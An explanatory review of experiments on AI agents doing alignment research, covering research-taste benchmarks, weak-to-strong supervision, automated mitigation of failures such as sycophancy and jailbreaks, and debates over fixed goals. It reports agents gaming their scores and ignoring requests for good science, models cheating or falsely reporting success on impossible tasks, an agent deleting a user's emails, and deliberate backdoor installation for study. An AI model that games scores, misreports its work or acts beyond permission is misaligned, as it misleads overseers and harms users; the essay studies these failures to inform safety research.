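| Measure used to choose agents | SWE-bench subset, weighted | SWE-bench subset, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
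|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, from the agent's test score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM, from the agent's test score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, from the whole line | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The SWE-bench subset is 60 repairs to real software, and Polyglot is a set of exercises in several programming languages. The correlations for the agents' own scores are weak but positive, so those scores were a poor guide but better than none. A correlation of 0.444 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how good the best descendant was (0.444² ≈ 0.20), and one of 0.778 for about three-fifths.

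The new measure uses descendants' results to predict descendants' results, so its advantage could have been circular. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by leaving out the branch that contained the best descendant, so the estimate had to come from the other branches. Part of the advantage is still statistical, because a line of agents has taken many more tests than a single agent and luck affects its pass rate less. Each system's correlations also come from its own tree, and the trees contained different agents.

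Each system had 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine started from an agent that solved 40 per cent of the 60 repairs and ended with one that solved 56.7 per cent, compared with 53.3 for DGM and 50.0 for SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over DGM was two repairs. Its lead on Polyglot was similar, at 30.5 per cent against 27.1 for DGM and 25.4 for SICA. Its saving in computing time is more impressive, since it used less than half as much as DGM on the repairs and about a seventh as much on Polyglot, partly because it ran tests and edits in parallel.

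This is good evidence that a result's own score can be a poor sign of where it leads, even when the people running the search care only about that score. But the better measure doesn't help predict where a new result will lead. An agent without children is the only member of its line, so the line's pass rate is the agent's own score. The system has to let some agents have children before it can tell them apart. It chooses partly at random, more so early in the run, which gives agents with modest scores a chance. A funder could do something similar by paying for two or three small follow-ups to an unpromising result and seeing how they turn out.

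### Judging safety proposals before anyone runs them

Follow-ups cost money, and research groups usually have to choose among proposals before any follow-ups have been done. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make this choice for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests had missed. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

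The researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, two of them preferred the same proposal only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, outside researchers agreed 68 per cent of the time with judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with those choices 77 per cent of the time.

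How often the researchers agree gives a rough idea of how accurate they could be. If each picks the better proposal with probability p and they make mistakes independently, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 53 per cent then corresponds to a p of about 0.62, and 77 per cent to about 0.87. These figures are optimistic because researchers who share the same training or follow the same fashions will make the same mistakes, which raises agreement without raising accuracy. The 0.87 figure also applies only to pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear.

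The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. A model that guessed would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 95 runs out of 100, so even Fable 5 was only just above guessing. The other models, including the later Claude Opus 5, did no better than chance.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were told to judge the research itself. When the experimenters hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting.

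A commenter on LessWrong's page for *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this objection for the researchers, who had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. Misreading caused 17 per cent of their disagreements, which better reading would fix. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Ten more minutes with the proposal would probably not resolve those, because they have to be tested by experiment.

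A deeper problem with using this test as evidence about foresight is that nobody carried out the proposals. A model that correctly saw promise in a proposal the researchers disliked would lose marks. The low scores show that current models don't share experienced researchers' preferences, but the researchers have not shown that they can pick what will matter. To test whether they can, someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and follow what other people built on the results.

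Two other benchmarks judge models against later events instead of using a panel. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two papers would gather citations faster. The models were quite bad at it, though the researchers suspect citations are a flawed measure of good research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far short on the concrete approaches. Popper would have expected roughly that, since a direction is easier to state in advance than a discovery. However, this comparison tests whether models can predict what a field will publish within a year, which is different from predicting which results will matter.

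### Choosing the next experiment

AI models do much better when they can try things. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave each model a fixed research problem and let it decide which experiments to run. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model and reported the results, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100 (a powerful AI chip) or 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight problems were of the kind that leading AI companies work on. The 24 human experts did the same task, with at least two on each problem, and their best attempt on each became the standard.

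The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score, the model would typically need about 17. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of the model's runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as an average expert's.

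The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Both trends are possible if scores level off late in a run, because a small gain in score then saves a lot of computing.

Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the *TASTE* comparison, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ. In *TASTE* a model reads two whole proposals and chooses between them, without ever learning whether the choice was good. In *TasteVal* somebody has already chosen the problem, and the model can use the result of each experiment to choose the next. Suppose each of a model's ideas has a 30 per cent chance of working. If the model can try six independent ideas instead of one, and recognise one that works, its chance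 of success rises from 30 per cent to 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent. *TasteVal* penalises wasted experiments, so a model can't try everything, but it can do well by learning quickly from results even if it didn't foresee them.

*TASTE* and *TasteVal* also score models differently. *TASTE* scores a model on its agreement with experts, so the model can't show that its judgement is better than theirs. On *TasteVal*, which scores a measured outcome, a model can beat the experts by doing something they would have advised against.

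Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but say that *TasteVal* doesn't cover picking problems. It also leaves out anything that happens after a run ends. An experiment that didn't improve the score but gave another team the method it needed two years later would count as wasted computing time.

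## What automated alignment researchers found when given a score

In the main 2026 experiments on automated alignment researchers, as in *TasteVal*, people chose the problems and agents received a score for each attempt. The agents made hundreds of attempts, and the experimenters kept records of the failures as well as the successes. Scientists seldom publish such records, which show what a group of researchers tried, what they dropped and how similar their ideas were.

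### Learning from a weak teacher

People may have to train very capable AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge. Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem. In their experiment, a weak model stood in for the human. It labeled training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model had to learn from those labels. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

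The score was the performance gap recovered:

(strong model's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 64.6 per cent with the teacher's labels, it has gained 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, and the score is 0.23. If it reaches 79.4 per cent, the score is 0.97.

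Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and got a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or about 800 agent-hours, and got 0.97. This cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and shared findings and code with the others.

This comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test was not strictly held out, and the best score from many attempts is usually partly due to luck.

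The methods' results on other tasks are more informative. Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, changing only their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in code. It relied on the strong model's judgement before training, and that judgement was much poorer for code.

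Wen and colleagues tried only one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's own judgements too crudely. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial leaves open whether the 0.97 method would work on a production model.

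The agents also succeeded with many approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method kept only half the training examples, mainly those whose labels matched how the strong model already grouped similar examples, and scored 0.75. This partly supports the claim that people can't tell in advance which ideas will work, although nobody recorded predictions for every approach and counted how many were wrong.

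### Vague directions and detailed plans

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. Every agent in one team had the same prompt, while each agent in the other was also given a different short, deliberately vague research direction. One direction, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation (drawing out a model's existing knowledge without labelled examples).

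To measure idea diversity, they had Claude sort the agents' ideas into 11 families and calculated the entropy of the result:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of agents working in the first family, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. With eight agents, the entropy is 0 bits if they all work in one family, 1 bit if they spread evenly over two, 2 bits over four, and 3 bits over eight.

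The agents with a common prompt soon converged on a few types of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The agents with different directions continued to try a wider range of methods, improved faster and finished with higher scores. Even so, the team with a common prompt reached almost three times the human score.

More detailed guidance did not help. Agents did much worse when they worked from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded good failed in practice. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing than with no workflow, because agents without one first ran a small experiment to check whether an idea's main assumption held. These findings come from development runs, which Wen and colleagues did not repeat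 at full scale.

They also prefer agents to evolutionary programs that keep or drop ideas based only on their scores. If an idea scores badly because its training became unstable, such a program may abandon it, while an agent can read the training log, correct a setting and try again. Stanley and Lehman's objection to scores applies less to agents that can find out why an idea scored badly before deciding whether to drop it.

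Agents also did better when each had a complete local copy of everyone's findings than when they searched a shared database by keyword. With a local copy, they could come across results they would not have known to look for, which is useful if stepping stones seldom resemble what they lead to.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to mitigate ten alignment failures that other researchers had already studied at length. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads).

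For each failure, four agents first wrote a shared literature survey. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed training methods for a small open model. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see each other's results on a leaderboard and worked for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored methods on three to five benchmarks. They measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each one, and took the geometric mean. A method that closes 80, 80 and 10 per cent of three gaps scores the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 0.4, while a method that closes half of each gap scores higher, at 0.5. A method that closes two gaps completely and leaves the third unchanged scores zero, so the overall score could hide a useful partial result, but the agents also saw the figure for each benchmark.

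The agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the best method for each failure closed between 26 per cent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for models that exploit a proxy for the user's goal). Each of these methods also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, and the gains carried over to larger models.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes these fixes as causing no loss of capability, but its appendix supports a weaker claim. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, and the check was too imprecise to reject drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points.

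### What the score was good for

Agents that optimised for a single benchmark learned little about the failure it was meant to measure. One team, scored on only one prompt-injection benchmark, closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent of the gap on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, so it made results on the second worse. A larger test on jailbreaks used three teams, each with a different benchmark. Each team did well on its own benchmark, but its winning method produced an average change close to zero on the others.

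Using several benchmarks gave a better guide, but it stopped being useful before the top of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues tested methods from different positions on the leaderboard with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the result. Lower ratings mean safer behaviour.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
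|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom 1 per cent | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom 10 per cent | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the lowest-scoring method to a middling one brought nearly all the improvement. For deception, the top-scoring method did no better than the middling one. This is only weak evidence, since there were four methods for each of two failures, but it suggests that a team could stop trying to raise the score earlier and spend the rest of its effort on other kinds of method.

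Two longer runs also levelled off. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, trying to reduce ten failures at once. On the larger of the two, they found their best acceptable method on the third day, then made 112 more submissions over 80 hours without finding a better acceptable one. Some submissions scored higher, but Chen and colleagues rejected them, mostly because the models had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. The plateau could mean that the search was stuck at a dead end or that it had got about as far as anyone could.

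Restricting what the agents could build with hurt their results more than any lack of effort did. In one sycophancy run, methods could only train the model to imitate example answers. The agents proposed more methods than in any comparable run, but closed only 4.5 per cent of the gap. They closed 18.7 per cent when they could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a teacher version of itself, and 26.4 per cent when they had no restrictions. Each figure comes from a single run. Arthur and Polak's circuits failed in a similar way without the full adder.

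Agents can also work directly on a production model instead of carrying over a method from a small one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The agent had used that same audit as its score, so the comparison is weak evidence about problems the audit doesn't cover.

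### Familiar ideas and human ideas

For each failure, the agents mostly settled on one kind of training. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which the agents had read before they began. But on jailbreaks and one other failure, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it did better.

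Averaged over the ten runs, the diversity of ideas stayed at about half its possible maximum and drifted down slightly while the best score kept rising. About 80 per cent of the final score came in the first quarter of a run, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the exploratory phase is the productive one.

That reading needs care, because a best-so-far score rises quickly at first even if nobody learns anything. Suppose 150 methods get random scores, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The best of the first 37 will average 37/38, or about 0.97, and the best of all 150 will average 150/151, or about 0.99. The run would then reach 98 per cent of its final score in the first quarter, without any change in diversity.

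Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

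The two groups sometimes had similar ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method both used the model's own answers as examples to train it to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their scores. The 30 runs in which agents began with one researcher's proposal scored about the same as the 30 in which they chose their own direction. Another test, on jailbreaks, compared seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents had the same idea, and seven in which each agent had a different one. Teams with different ideas started out more diverse than teams with a shared idea (1.9 bits against 1.5), but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, diversity in all three groups was near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. The teams without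 human ideas finished with the highest scores, though the difference was too small to mean much.

Chen and colleagues then tried to force novelty. For sycophancy and power seeking, they let agents train only methods that an AI judge, after searching the web, found sufficiently surprising. This resembles Lehman and Stanley's novelty search, but the judge compared each method with published work instead of earlier attempts in the same run, and the agents still pursued the score.

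| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winner, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winner, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Score, compared with no filter | Higher | About the same |
| Petri audit, compared with no filter | Worse | Much safer |

The filter therefore did not lower the score, and on power seeking it led to a method that did much better in the audit. On sycophancy, the new winner was barely safer than the untrained model. Each failure had only one filtered run, so luck could explain either result.

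### Three case studies at Arcadia Impact

In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes three of its own runs. In each, four to six Claude agents worked for several hours or more and submitted one hypothesis and result at a time. A hidden test scored each submission, and the score went on a public leaderboard.

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented associations, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together, without making the model incoherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. Arcadia's team then copied the agents' conversations from various points in the run and asked the copies what they were trying to do. Some agents' answers showed they had at times been working only for the score.

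In the second run, the agents had to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue) that would survive further training. Such backdoors are useful for studying whether safety training removes hidden behaviour. The agents' first methods got top scores, so the score no longer separated good methods from better ones. The agents then devised harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that survived random retraining.

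Arcadia's team considers this by far the most successful of the three runs. They think that once the agents could no longer raise the score, they were free to pursue the task's purpose. This is evidence for Stanley and Lehman's view, but the agents had not given up the goal. They were still working toward a backdoor that lasted, and they replaced an uninformative score with stricter ones, much as SAGA's agents rewrote the scores for their antibiotics. The three runs also had different tasks, and the second may have suited the agents better. To know whether saturation helped, Arcadia would need to run the same task with a score that the agents could not max out.

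The third task was to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community. An AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed because the agents had started gaming the score, and they mostly continued when the researchers asked them to do good science instead. Agents also gamed their scores in the other two studies. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods for gaming, and none of the 39 was a reported winner.

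Arcadia repeated the second and third runs, and the new agents behaved much like the original ones. In the second, they again decided that the score was saturated, built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies. The rerun of the third used a different Claude model and lasted 16 hours instead of six, yet both sets of agents independently found the same main piece of evidence. Rerunning a search may therefore add less variety than expected.

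### Why agents make the same choices

Agents built on the same model tend to rate the same idea highest. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment in which 120 agents each chose an AI safety project. Their choices overlapped as much as if each agent had picked at random from about 60 equally likely projects, which would put about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents on the same project. When agents instead listed options, weighted each by how promising it looked and drew one at random according to those weights, their choices overlapped only as much as random picks from about 890 projects, which would produce about eight matching pairs.

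The gain came from drawing a project at random, since listing options and then taking the favourite did not clearly help. A draw sometimes assigns an agent a project it rates as less promising, and nobody measured whether the drawn projects were any good. Fantl can therefore only offer a judgment that the draw is usually worthwhile when many agents are choosing at once.

Seeing what others have done can make the crowding worse. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), agents chose which research papers to look at, and some could see how often earlier agents had chosen each one. Falsely raising the starting counts of randomly selected papers redirected the agents' attention. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that, in a network of agents run by 35 laboratories, showing agents one another's scores also led them to crowd around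 an early leader.

Maier also reports that 90 per cent of human papers on one topic introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' studies. However, the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, while the agents' studies had not gone through any such selection.

A shared leaderboard still helps. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum and leaderboard in a sycophancy run, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap instead of 23.3. Repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than this difference, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

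### Why the first two studies disagree about diversity

Wen and colleagues found that different directions helped a team, while Chen and colleagues found that different human ideas did not. Wen's agents received a vague phrase and worked out the rest, whereas Chen's received a complete proposal and were told to implement it faithfully before trying anything else. Wen and colleagues also found detailed ideas unhelpful, so the studies agree on that point.

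The tasks differed too. Published methods scored only about 0.2 on most of Wen's tests, and nobody knew which kind of method would do much better, so it made sense to try many kinds. For sycophancy or jailbreaks, researchers had already published remedies that partly worked. A team that starts with the right family of methods gains less from looking at others, and may lose time.

Chen's agents also began with a shared survey of the literature, whether or not they were given a human idea. The survey gave every agent a range of possible methods, so an extra proposal added little new. The survey may also have pushed them towards whatever the literature favoured. Chen and colleagues point out that their test therefore measures the effect of who chose the starting direction, and does not show whether human ideas help.

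The number of benchmarks may also matter. Wen's agents could raise their single score with many unrelated methods, including ones that suited only that dataset. Chen's agents had to improve several benchmarks together, which rules out such narrow methods and probably leaves fewer kinds that work. If so, agents would converge partly because the score rightly excluded the alternatives.

Finally, both studies base their main finding on few runs. Wen and colleagues compared one team with one other. Chen and colleagues followed ten runs over time, each on a different failure, and found that diversity did not track success. But the best score in a run can never fall, so comparing it with flat or falling diversity can't show how a more diverse team would have done. Their 21 jailbreak teams are better evidence, but the extra diversity in those teams vanished so soon that they hardly tested its lasting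 effects.

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, varied the diversity of agents' ideas directly. Their agents entered old machine-learning contests, starting with up to five ideas for each. The prompts encouraged some agents to produce varied ideas and asked others for similar ones. Over 22 contests and ten runs of each, asking for similar ideas lowered the share of attempts that won a medal by 6.9 percentage points in one kind of agent and 8.4 in another. Asking for similar ideas might hurt an agent in other ways, but this is the best evidence of the three that variety at the start helps. It fits Wen's result, and it doesn't conflict with Chen's if agents need variety mainly when they don't yet know which kind of method works.

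### A distant goal whose steps earn no score

In all these experiments the agents quickly learned how each attempt had scored, and most partial successes raised the score. Stanley and Lehman's argument is about goals whose necessary steps don't raise the score, and may even lower it, until the last one is in place. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that evaluations of research agents have been limited to narrow tasks with easily verified results. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that agents can't work out from a score which direction to take, and that without outside direction they tend to make small refinements to their current best result. The backdoor run came closest to testing this because its score stopped rising, but the score stopped rising because the agents had already succeeded at the task as set.

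A proper test needs a goal that is several steps away, with a route that the experimenters know and the agents don't. A research group could use an unpublished result of its own, such as a training method that depends on four earlier findings, none of which improves the final score alone. The group would first score every step to confirm that the score stays flat or falls until the end. Woolley and Stanley did not report such scores for the ancestors of the Skull.

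Teams of agents would then work with the same model, literature and budget, under four sets of instructions:

| Team | Goal | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stated | The goal's score after every attempt |
| B | Stated | The agents' own reasoning, with no score until the end |
| C | Stated | The score, plus a store of the best result of each kind, as in quality diversity |
| D | None | Whatever the agents find most interesting |

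At the end, evaluators would run everything each team had kept through a held-out test of the goal. They would also search the records for the four findings and note whether a team never reached a finding, reached it and dropped it, or kept it and failed to build on it. The held-out test would determine success, because the agents might reach the goal without those findings.

Stanley and Lehman's experiments don't show whether the score or the goal does the harm, and Team B separates the two. If B succeeds more often than A, the score did the harm and the goal did not. If D beats both A and B, that is much stronger support for giving up the goal. If A does as well as the other teams, agents can reason their way past an unhelpful score, which the maze robots could not do. Team C would show whether storing varied results is enough to fix the problem while keeping the score.

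A second stage could test whether the results are useful for other purposes. Each new team would receive one earlier team's complete records and a goal that nobody had mentioned before. Team D's records might be the most useful here even if Team D had done worst in the first stage.

Twenty runs for each set of instructions would usually be enough to tell a success rate of 50 per cent from one of 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour each, so a run with five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. Eighty such runs would cost about $77,000, not including the chips for their experiments. The group would have to repeat the test with several unpublished results, because any one of them might suit a particular way of searching.

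## Whether to give automated alignment researchers fixed goals

Nobody has run that experiment yet, and in the meantime AI companies have to tell their agents what to do. Some researchers would give agents the problems where progress can be scored well and leave the rest to people. The stepping-stone argument is a reason to also have agents explore broad directions and keep results that don't improve any score. Other researchers warn that unscored work is the most dangerous kind to delegate, because nobody can reliably check it.

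### Handing over the problems that have a score

Wen and colleagues argue that because human researchers are scarce, the time they spend on well-specified problems is taken from the "vaguer, riskier bets" that most need human judgement. They would therefore give the well-specified problems to agents and leave exploration to people.

Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They consider such work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark determines whether a fix works, so an agent cannot succeed just by persuading a fallible reviewer. *Takes on automating alignment* (2026) likewise recommends looking for tasks where models can optimize a metric, whether the tasks improve alignment directly or indirectly.

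Under this plan, people have to build the tests, and Wen and colleagues expect that to become the main bottleneck. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, gives an idea of how much work this can take. Alignment auditors look for hidden flaws in a model, and Marks wants to judge their tools by how much they help AI agents find flaws that researchers have planted in test models. One such test model took 8 to 12 months of one person's work, though Marks thinks another would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

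The plan could also shrink exploration as a share of all research. Suppose ten researchers divide their time equally between scored and exploratory work, and then hand the scored half to agents who do 50 times as much of it. Exploration doubles, from 5 units to 10, while scored work grows from 5 units to 250. Exploration falls from half of the total to about 4 per cent, even though every person now does nothing else. (These figures are invented.)

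### Broad directions and results that raise no score

If alignment needs ideas that don't improve the measured scores, agents that pursue those scores may never find them, however many copies a company runs. Stanley and Lehman's argument would then favour giving agents a broad direction, such as studying how models come to have goals, and storing whatever they find. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this for AI agents that do alignment research, but several people have defended parts of it.

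The AI researcher Richard Ngo comes closest, in replies to Marks. Ngo thinks that great science produces new concepts, which nobody can compare with the old ones on a single scale, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. Ngo argues that if physicists had started optimising a number after Galileo, they could not have known which number would lead to later physics.

Ngo is writing about people, though, and says that judging the quality of research is a scientist's core skill. An agent without that skill would gain much less from the same freedom.

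Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, and defends only the metric in the proposal. Marks also points out that a test can come after a discovery. For example, physicists in 1945 caused a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists had thought possible, which proved that they understood the atom. Similarly, someone with an unexpected insight can look for a problem that nobody could solve without it.

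Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue for broad exploration in automated AI research generally. They say that a program with its own research agenda would have to do something like basic research, because a new method's potential is hard to predict. Human researchers deal with this uncertainty by working in several schools of thought at once.

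Wen and colleagues also offer some support, although they favour scored problems. Their agents did better with vague directions than with detailed ideas, and they wonder whether agents need research taste or only diversity. But their agents had a score to separate good ideas from bad ones. Without a score, a more diverse team leaves someone with more results to judge.

### Flawed work that passes review

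Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could lead a company to release a dangerous model even if none of the agents is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Before a release, the company needs an overall estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. Producing it involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

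One such task is combining pieces of evidence that may share a mistake. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 30 per cent chance of being false, the chance is 30 per cent. The papers look the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to notice the shared assumption.

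Another is steering a body of research, which includes judging whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the research is broad enough. Bowkis and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but a policy of broad exploration would depend on it.

People make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to catch:

- Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.
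- Agents make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so tell the model that it is taking a test.
- Copies of one model share blind spots.
- Agents can produce more work than people have time to read.
- Some correct solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. In alignment, a company might discover the error only after releasing the model.

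Bowkis and colleagues also cite the developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 per cent of the time. These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because most of it is possible. But an agent exploring a vague question will often meet a problem it cannot solve, and nobody may know that the problem has no solution.

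The objection applies to scored research as well. Someone still has to decide what a high score means for a more powerful model, and if agents write their own metrics, a flaw in one will spread to all the work that optimises it. The danger also depends on how people use a result. A flawed finding in a safety assessment could contribute to a disaster, while one that only suggests the next experiment will usually just waste computing time. This is a reason to let unscored results guide the search but require a held-out test before anyone relies on them.

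### Systems that are hard to predict

Ecoffet and colleagues focus on the search itself. The designer of an ordinary search specifies roughly what the program should achieve, while the designer of an open-ended search sets only the incentives, much as a regulator does for an economy. The results can be far removed from those incentives.

Pursuing fixed goals with living things has had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but the people who released cane toads in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they had targeted.

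Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two imagined societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, an agency controls what scientists study and what they tell one another. The first society might publish the design of a weapon, and the second would probably make slow progress. Ecoffet and colleagues do not know what mix of freedom and control would be best, and say they have few confident recommendations.

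Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. On the definition they use, such a system keeps producing results that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn from. If the observer stops learning at some point, some later results will always be harder to predict than earlier ones. They conclude that a safety check today may not cover what the system produces later.

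The conclusion holds if the overseer learns nothing new. But the same definition implies that an overseer who keeps studying the results gets better at predicting them, so safety depends partly on whether oversight can keep up.

In one of their examples, an agent on the OpenClaw platform was told to ask before acting. It lost that instruction when it compressed its memory, then began deleting its user's emails. The agent was pursuing an assigned task, so the incident illustrates a danger of long runs, whether or not the goal is fixed. Wen and colleagues also failed to predict any of the ways their agents gamed a fixed score.

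Current research agents may be too predictable to explore well. When Arcadia Impact repeated two of its runs, the new agents made much the same choices as the first agents had.

Sheth and colleagues would allow more exploration where failures do little harm, and they list automating interpretability research, the study of what happens inside models, as one opportunity. An agent that experiments on a small model on an isolated computer poses much less risk than one that can change its own instructions and send emails.

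### Three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In number-driven work, they mainly ask whether a measurement improved. In empirical work, which Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask whether an explanation fits the data and what it predicts. In conceptual work, they can evaluate a claim only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance but not conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

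Each of the three positions is strongest in a different one of these categories, though Carlsmith does not use the categories to settle how much freedom agents should have.

| Kind of research | Example in alignment | Position with the best case |
|---|---|---|
| Number-driven | Making a model less sycophantic | Give agents a fixed goal and a score |
| Empirical | Finding out why a model begins to misbehave | Give agents a broad direction and keep unexpected results |
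| Conceptual | Arguing that a new model is safe to release | Keep people closely involved |

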